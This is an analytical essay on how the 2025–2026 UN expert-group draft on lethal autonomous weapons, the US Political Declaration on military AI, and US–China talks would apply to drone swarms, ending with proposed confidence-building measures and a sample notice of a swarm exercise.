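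In 2023 the parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) a new task (United Nations, 2025). The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. It met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who kept a running draft.

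Most of the provisions discussed below come from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025. Governments changed much of that draft before September 2026. A week after the 2026 text was adopted, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

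### Which swarms the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of "one or more weapons" and other components that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator carrying out any of those steps. A system still qualifies if an operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

The final version classifies a system by what it "is capable of" doing. Hours before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this wording. By that understanding, what matters is who determines the targets, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed the system. People planning an attack may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides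 which members to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

Suppose an operator selects three tanks on a screen, and three drones hold an auction to decide which drone hits which tank. The chair's explanation implies that the auction alone would not make the swarm an autonomous weapon system, because a person chose all three targets. If the operator told the drones to attack any tank in a valley, the swarm would qualify. The text therefore does little to regulate how a swarm divides tasks among its drones, and the illustrative self-organization clause goes well beyond it.

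Because the test is capability, a swarm that could do both would count even when an operator chose every target. China's Atlas, which reportedly identified a command vehicle among three similar targets, would probably qualify. The five drones in Auterion's demonstration would not if they could only track the patches that the operator marked. But an observer who saw them hit the tank could not tell what else their software could do.

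The chair's explanation is not part of the adopted text, though Colombia wants future work to rely on it. The uncertainty may have been necessary for agreement. The legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### Limits on an operation

Under the December draft, states should make sure that commanders can anticipate and control the effects of autonomous weapons. One way is to limit the types of target, the operation's duration and area, and the number of engagements the weapons can undertake autonomously.

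The draft sets no numerical limits. A commander could authorize 500 autonomous attacks over a week and still comply, as long as the effects remained predictable and controllable. States could also own and launch as many drones as they liked, so these restrictions would not replace the illustrative scale clause. The draft also permits some autonomous engagements that the autonomy clause forbids.

Under another provision, a system should not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The draft does not define "mission parameters". In the earlier auction example, drone B took over target 1 after an air-defence gun destroyed drone A. The swarm did not modify its parameters if they were "destroy these three targets", but it did if they included "A attacks target 1". Even then, its owner could argue that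 the change was not significant.

Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, favoured a permissive reading. Its delegate said the provision did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorized, and gave navigation and self-protection as examples. Both are much less contentious than handing a target to another drone.

### One system or many

The words "one or more weapons" allow a whole swarm to count as a single system, and drones that exchange bids and targets are arguably "functionally integrated". But a drone that can find and attack a target by itself also fits the description, and what the limits permit depends on whether the system is taken to be the swarm or each drone.

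Suppose a commander allows each system 10 autonomous attacks on tanks, within one hour and five square kilometres, and then launches 100 drones that explode on impact.

| Limit | If the swarm is one system | If each drone is a system |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks only | No drone may attack anything else | The same |
| One hour | The whole swarm must stop after an hour | Drones with half-hour batteries never reach the limit, so replacements could continue the attack all day |
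| Five square kilometres | All the drones share one area | With separate areas, the drones could cover 500 square kilometres |
| Ten attacks | Ten in total | Up to 100, since each drone can attack only once |
| No significant change to mission parameters | B may take over A's target if it was on the swarm's list | B's own target changes, so a human may have to intervene |

Counting a swarm as one system limits the scale of its attacks more strictly but gives its drones more freedom to reassign targets. A state could therefore prefer to call its swarm many systems when counting attacks and one system when its drones exchange targets. The draft's phrase "the scale of the operation" favours adding up the attacks of all the drones. A limit of ten attacks would restrain single-use drones only under this reading, because each drone attacks only once. Negotiators would have to specify whether the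 list of targets in the mission parameters belongs to the group or to each drone.

Even with a clear rule, a swarm could exceed its limit. If jamming split the 100 drones into five groups that could not contact one another, each group might act as if all ten attacks were still available, and the total could reach 50. Engineers could prevent this before launch by giving only ten drones permission to attack. However, if one of those drones were shot down, its permission would be lost, and the surviving drones could not safely reissue it without confirmation that the lost drone had not already attacked.

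The draft also says that people should be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in good time, or that the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. The second option is more dependable for a swarm, because an order to stop might not reach every drone, while a timer that disables each drone would work without a radio link.

### What governments removed

The adopted report omits some of these provisions. At the meeting a week after the adoption, France's delegate listed elements missing from the report, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still commenting on such a provision hours before the adoption, so the group probably dropped or weakened it that evening.

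France also noted that the text omits legal reviews for modified weapons. The US delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The omission is serious for swarms because a software update can change which targets the drones select.

Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. A traceability requirement would have given negotiators a basis for demanding records of who ordered each attack.

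The report may have kept the limits on scale. They were still in the draft when the last session opened, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and France, Brazil and Cuba did not mention them when listing what the report had lost. Brazil said the report still contained a baseline of measures for human control, but Panama said it lacked guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice.

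The chair had already deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion also matters for verification because inspectors can look for a stockpile in peacetime, but decisions about how to use a weapon leave little to inspect until a war begins.

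### How the text deals with compliance

The December draft leaves each state to monitor its own compliance. Governments would review their own weapons for legality and investigate possible violations internally. The draft encourages them to exchange "relevant practices" on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It provides for no inspections and would not require states to declare how many autonomous weapons they own or share the results of investigations with other governments.

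Suppose 40 drones hit a column of vehicles within a minute, and the victim accuses the attacker of exceeding its limit on autonomous engagements. The attacker would investigate itself. The victim would not know how many of the 40 strikes an operator had approved. It would not know the limit either, because the commander would not have to publish it and could claim afterwards that it had always been 40. Depositing a hash of the order before the attack would at least rule out that excuse.

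According to the transcript, France's delegate said that the final report contained "verification measures". The transcript was produced by speech recognition, and the chair's summary of the report mentions no checks by one state on another, so the delegate probably meant tests and reviews that states carry out on their own weapons. Türkiye said it understood that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data, which inspectors would need to examine a swarm's software.

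The voluntary exchanges could still be somewhat useful. The US delegate recommended them as a confidence-building measure, and India wanted states to discuss how they were implementing the agreed elements at home. If each government explained whether it counted a swarm as one system or many, the others would know how to interpret its promises, but they would not know whether it kept them.

### The November conference

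The next decision fell to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

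The talks ran through the final night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. Delegates gave the experts two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The delegates could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding one, Ziegler notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

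News reports differ on which states they blame. The Guardian emphasizes Russia's objections, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked a stronger mandate.

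In September, Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form it takes. The United States wanted the experts to spend several more years working out how existing law applies, partly in specialized subgroups. China committed itself to very little, supporting the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

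European governments differed mainly over how hard to push. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol, and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that included some political commitments. France could support a negotiating mandate but was willing to compromise, and the United Kingdom put more weight on preserving consensus.

In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

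In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In a paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) had called for treaty negotiations in 2027 and for two rules that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, a ban Human Rights Watch also wants. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

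Together, these rules would limit swarms considerably. Drones could still select tanks as targets on their own, but not soldiers in a trench. They also could not select white pickup trucks like those the software proposed as targets in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials, even if soldiers were driving them, because a pickup becomes a military target through its use, not its nature.

### Rules without inspections

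A sceptic could dismiss any rule of this kind as empty. A government that obeys it cannot tell whether its rivals do, and a state that cheats runs little risk of exposure. Jamming would stop the obedient government's attacks but not the cheating state's, so the states most willing to obey would be at the greatest disadvantage.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which have no formal inspections. Although the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, many other states gave up the weapons and destroyed their stocks. After the convention's talks stalled in 2021, Amnesty International UK quoted campaigner Verity Coyle, who urged committed states to seek the same kind of "breakthrough" outside the convention.

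Those treaties benefit from evidence that would be missing here. A mine stays in the ground, so a deminer can identify its type, and a state that has banned all mines cannot justify new ones. An autonomous drone strike leaves the same wreckage as a piloted one. The Geneva text also permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so even proof that a state had used one would not prove a violation.

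The mine and cluster munition bans have not withstood every threat either. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. This shows that governments may abandon such a rule when a hostile neighbour has not accepted it. But they announced their departure instead of secretly laying mines, which suggests that the treaty did bind them while they were members.

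The sceptic's argument is weakest against rules that protect civilians. An army usually gains little by letting drones attack buses, so it has reason to forbid such attacks whatever the enemy does, and its lawyers and engineers can build the restriction into the software. However, an army that obeyed a limit on the number of autonomous attacks could lose to an enemy that ignored it. Such a limit would also do little to calm a crisis, since neither side would know whether the other's swarm was waiting for a human order.

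If the experts fail to agree by 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, where no single government could block it. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the work between forums. Singapore's delegate added that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out.

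## Voluntary declarations and talks on military AI

Governments that reject binding rules on autonomous weapons may still accept voluntary ones, which are easier to adopt but less reliable because states are free to drop them. In November 2026, the United States opposed a binding treaty and backed voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that an American president can adopt voluntary measures without asking Congress, and that any state can drop them to protest a rival's behaviour.

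### The Political Declaration

The main American initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington unveiled in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce its text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop it. The Declaration contains ten measures that apply to all military AI, from payroll software to weapons. Five matter most for swarms:

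- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences, including weapons.
- Personnel should understand a system's limits well enough to avoid trusting it too much.
- Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses.
- Testing should be rigorous and continue throughout a system's life. If the system keeps learning, its owner should make sure that its safety features still work.
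- Safeguards should let people respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating the system.

The other measures cover putting the principles into practice, legal reviews, unintended bias, care by personnel, and documentation. None of the ten limits the size of a swarm, requires a human to approve each attack, or stops drones from exchanging targets. A state could field 5,000 drones that choose their own targets and still comply if it had tested them thoroughly and trained their operators.

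The documentation measure calls for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel. Steene and Jenks explain that these are the state's own personnel, not foreigners. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the Declaration, but each decides what is appropriate.

By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). They included Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not China, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The endorsers planned to meet for the first time in Washington in March 2024.

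The Declaration's standing in Washington has since weakened. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use and treats the idea of AI responsibility with suspicion. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as AI that serves warfighting instead of social or political ideology, and rejected "equitable AI". The Declaration's measure on bias is based on a Pentagon principle called "Equitable", so Hegseth has rejected the principle behind at least one of the ten measures. The measures on testing and deactivation may last longer, because armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that work.

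The United States has also faced some pressure for more caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists a dispute with the AI company Anthropic among the factors affecting the administration's thinking. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

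### The summits on responsible military AI

The United States presented the Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague. Governments at the summit issued a separate non-binding statement promising to use military AI in line with their international legal obligations, as IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported. The United States and China both supported the statement. A second summit followed in Seoul in 2024.

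In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit signed its closing document, *Pathways to Action*. The United States and China both declined, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Grantland and colleagues link the American refusal to a wider retreat from multilateral efforts. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House had complained that too many such efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations.

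That complaint is hard to reconcile with the US proposal in Geneva for voluntary guidelines instead of a treaty. The US refusal to sign a voluntary document suggests that Washington objects to more than legal obligations.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress in talks with each other. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi reopened talks between their armed forces and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. A year later, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover conventional drones.

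It also required little of either side. *AI and International Stability* (2021), the CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre that proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, observes that most states would sign such a promise only if it already matched their practice. Leaders have strong reasons to keep nuclear decisions for themselves, but a commander whose swarm could make 300 attacks in a minute has much more to gain by delegating attack decisions to it.

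President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that the two governments' accounts of the meeting differed. The White House announced shared positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not confirm.

In September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet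 by November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described an agreement on military AI in two different ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

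The two versions would restrict a swarm very differently. Suppose a general orders an attack on an airfield and 300 drones then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the second version because a human launched the operation. It breaks the first if each choice of target counts as a military decision, and it also breaks the illustrative autonomy clause. A rival could not easily check compliance with either version. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

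### Measures that could apply to swarms

Horowitz and Scharre propose more specific measures, including talks between academics and between armed forces, a code of conduct, and common standards for testing. UNIDIR published a similar list, which Puscas discusses along with governments' reactions in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the proposals cover military AI in general. The table adapts six measures to swarms.

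| Measure | What a state would disclose | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | Its test procedure, such as the share of radio messages it blocks and how many drones must still obey a recall | Results for a particular model |
| Notice of exercises | Dates, area, models and number of drones | Software and radio frequencies |
| Expert talks | Published research and definitions, such as whether a swarm counts as one weapon or many | Everything official, since the participants do not speak for governments |
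| Military talks | Who may authorize an attack, and what drones do if they lose contact or come under fire | Plans for a particular war |
| Hotline | During an incident, which drones it owns, whether it still controls them, and how long they can keep flying | The cause, until it has investigated |
| Incident reports | Time, place, model, damage, whether a person or a program made the error, and the correction | The code containing the fault |

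Governments using a hotline would need the information on flying time because leaders might agree to a ceasefire but be unable to recall their drones. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that a peace treaty had been signed. If a swarm out of contact can fly for another 40 minutes, the other side needs to know that attacks during that time may not be deliberate.

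Shoker and colleagues suggest that disclosing a weakness would make a later claim of malfunction more believable. If a navy had reported that sea glare sometimes caused its drones to mistake fishing boats for landing craft, a rival might accept that explanation after an accident. The rival could also learn from the report how to fool the drones. Reporting the fault only after fixing it would reveal less, but would not help explain an accident that happened before the fix.

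At a workshop in May 2024, UNIDIR asked government delegates to score its proposals from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for impact. Military talks about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. Sharing good testing practices scored 3.5 and 3.2, and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored 3.0 and 3.2. A new UN expert group scored lowest, with 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas warns that the results do not represent all UN members, and most of the gaps between scores are small.

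### A sample notice of a swarm exercise

UNIDIR's list does not include notice of exercises, but other fields have precedents. A UN expert group on outer space recommended notice of planned launches and of manoeuvres that could endanger other spacecraft. The Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice of large army exercises. The following notice applies the same period to a swarm exercise and uses the Kite attack drone and Tern scout from the earlier type-rule example.

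| Notice of a swarm exercise | |
|---|---|
| From | Ministry of Defence, State A |
| To | Defence ministries of all participating states |
| Date of notice | 1 March 2027 |
| Purpose | To practise defending a coastal airfield against a landing |
| Dates and times | 12 to 14 April 2027, 06:00 to 12:00 UTC |
| Area | A circle of 15 km radius around the Port Alder range, up to 1,500 m altitude; centre 90 km from the nearest border |
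| Drones | 120 Kites and 30 Terns |
| Largest launch in one hour | 150 drones |
| Weapons | 20 Kites will carry live explosives on 14 April; all other drones will be unarmed |
| Human control | An operator will approve each attack |
| Self-organization | Drones will set their own routes and may take over targets from lost drones |
| Loss of contact | A drone without contact for 30 seconds will break off its attack and land inside the area |
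| Observers | Two per state, 3 km from the launch site, with cameras and radar approved by the host |
| Emergency contact | Duty officer, by the agreed military channel, at all hours during the exercise |
| Follow-up | Within 14 days, a report of the number launched, any drone that left the area, and any attack without approval |

Observers could check the dates, the area and the number of drones launched, but not whether an operator had approved each attack. A drone that left the area and flew straight for the border at 100 kilometres an hour would take 45 minutes to cover the 75 kilometres. A neighbour who detected it early would have time to call the duty officer, whereas a ship's crew in a close encounter might not.

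If a treaty also had a type rule, a state would be tempted to leave the line on self-organization out of its test announcements. State A's Kites already count as swarm weapons, but announcing the same test with its Larks would add all 5,000 Larks to its total.

A state could also use a notice as cover for assembling an attack force. Russia moved troops into Belarus for an announced exercise shortly before invading Ukraine from there in February 2022. A neighbour should therefore compare a notice with other intelligence, such as signs that the state is moving spare drones and ammunition towards the border.

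### Why states hold back

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Scharre point out that teaching a rival to test its weapons properly would also make those weapons more effective. An opponent's unreliable swarm might attack the wrong ship during a crisis, but it might also miss its targets in a war. A government has to decide whether it worries more about a mistaken attack or a more effective enemy.

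Some states worry that voluntary measures could replace a treaty. In Geneva, a group of countries seeking binding rules insisted that confidence-building measures must not be a substitute for them, while Türkiye wanted to give such measures priority. Puscas thinks this concern may have affected the scores for a code of conduct, since supporting one could weaken a state's demand for a treaty.

The danger may also seem remote because, as Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024, reported uses of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not appear to provoke more retaliation than piloted drones did. That is weak reassurance about a crisis between states at peace, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war.

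Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a Chinese view that verification can favour the stronger side and that trust should come first. Suppose one state has 50,000 attack drones at 40 bases and its rival has 5,000 at three. If both declare their bases, the weaker state learns that it is outnumbered but gives its rival the locations of all three bases it would need to bomb.

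This argument has force, but China may be the stronger side in small drones because it can probably make many more of them. Exchanging stockpile figures might therefore expose American weakness. The United States could still benefit more than China from learning where the other side's drones were if it had better means of striking them.

The Western reply is that modest measures can create trust where little exists. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. They did not need to trust each other first, but they shared a recent fear of nuclear war. The United States and China have not yet had a comparable scare from an accident between drone swarms.

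Chinese opinion also varies. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. The channels announced in 2026 also suggest that Beijing will accept some communication before there is trust, though accepting foreign observers at a swarm exercise would be a much larger step.

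### Whether declarations change behaviour

A critic could argue that governments sign declarations because they require nothing of them. The Political Declaration partly supports this view. Its oversight measure reflects reviews that the Pentagon already required before developing and fielding most autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had adopted a principle on bias in 2020. American compliance is therefore weak evidence of the Declaration's influence. Better evidence would be another country that introduced such reviews because it had endorsed the text.

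Horowitz and Scharre argue that public principles can still help officials within a government. For example, an engineer who wants another month to test whether a swarm responds to a recall command can cite the minister's commitment. This is plausible, but only if the minister still supports the commitment.

The evidence is better for narrow, routine exchanges. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, under a Cold War-era arrangement. Both countries benefit from not mistaking a test for a nuclear attack, and American satellites can detect launches that Russia doesn't announce.

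Voluntary reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have worked less well. States are supposed to declare their laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research, but Puscas describes the reports as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, though unwillingness is the bigger problem. Even honest mistakes can raise suspicion when a report conflicts with public information.

A swarm notice would fall between these cases. Like a missile test, an exercise is a specific event that others may be able to observe, but satellites would be much less likely to detect 150 small drones than a long-range missile. Checking the notice would therefore require observers or nearby radars.

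Puscas also finds that governments have reacted sternly when others abruptly stopped long-standing voluntary reporting. Routine notices might therefore become harder to abandon after many years. The Political Declaration was less than three years old when the Pentagon changed its approach to responsible AI, so it had had little time to become hard to abandon in this way.
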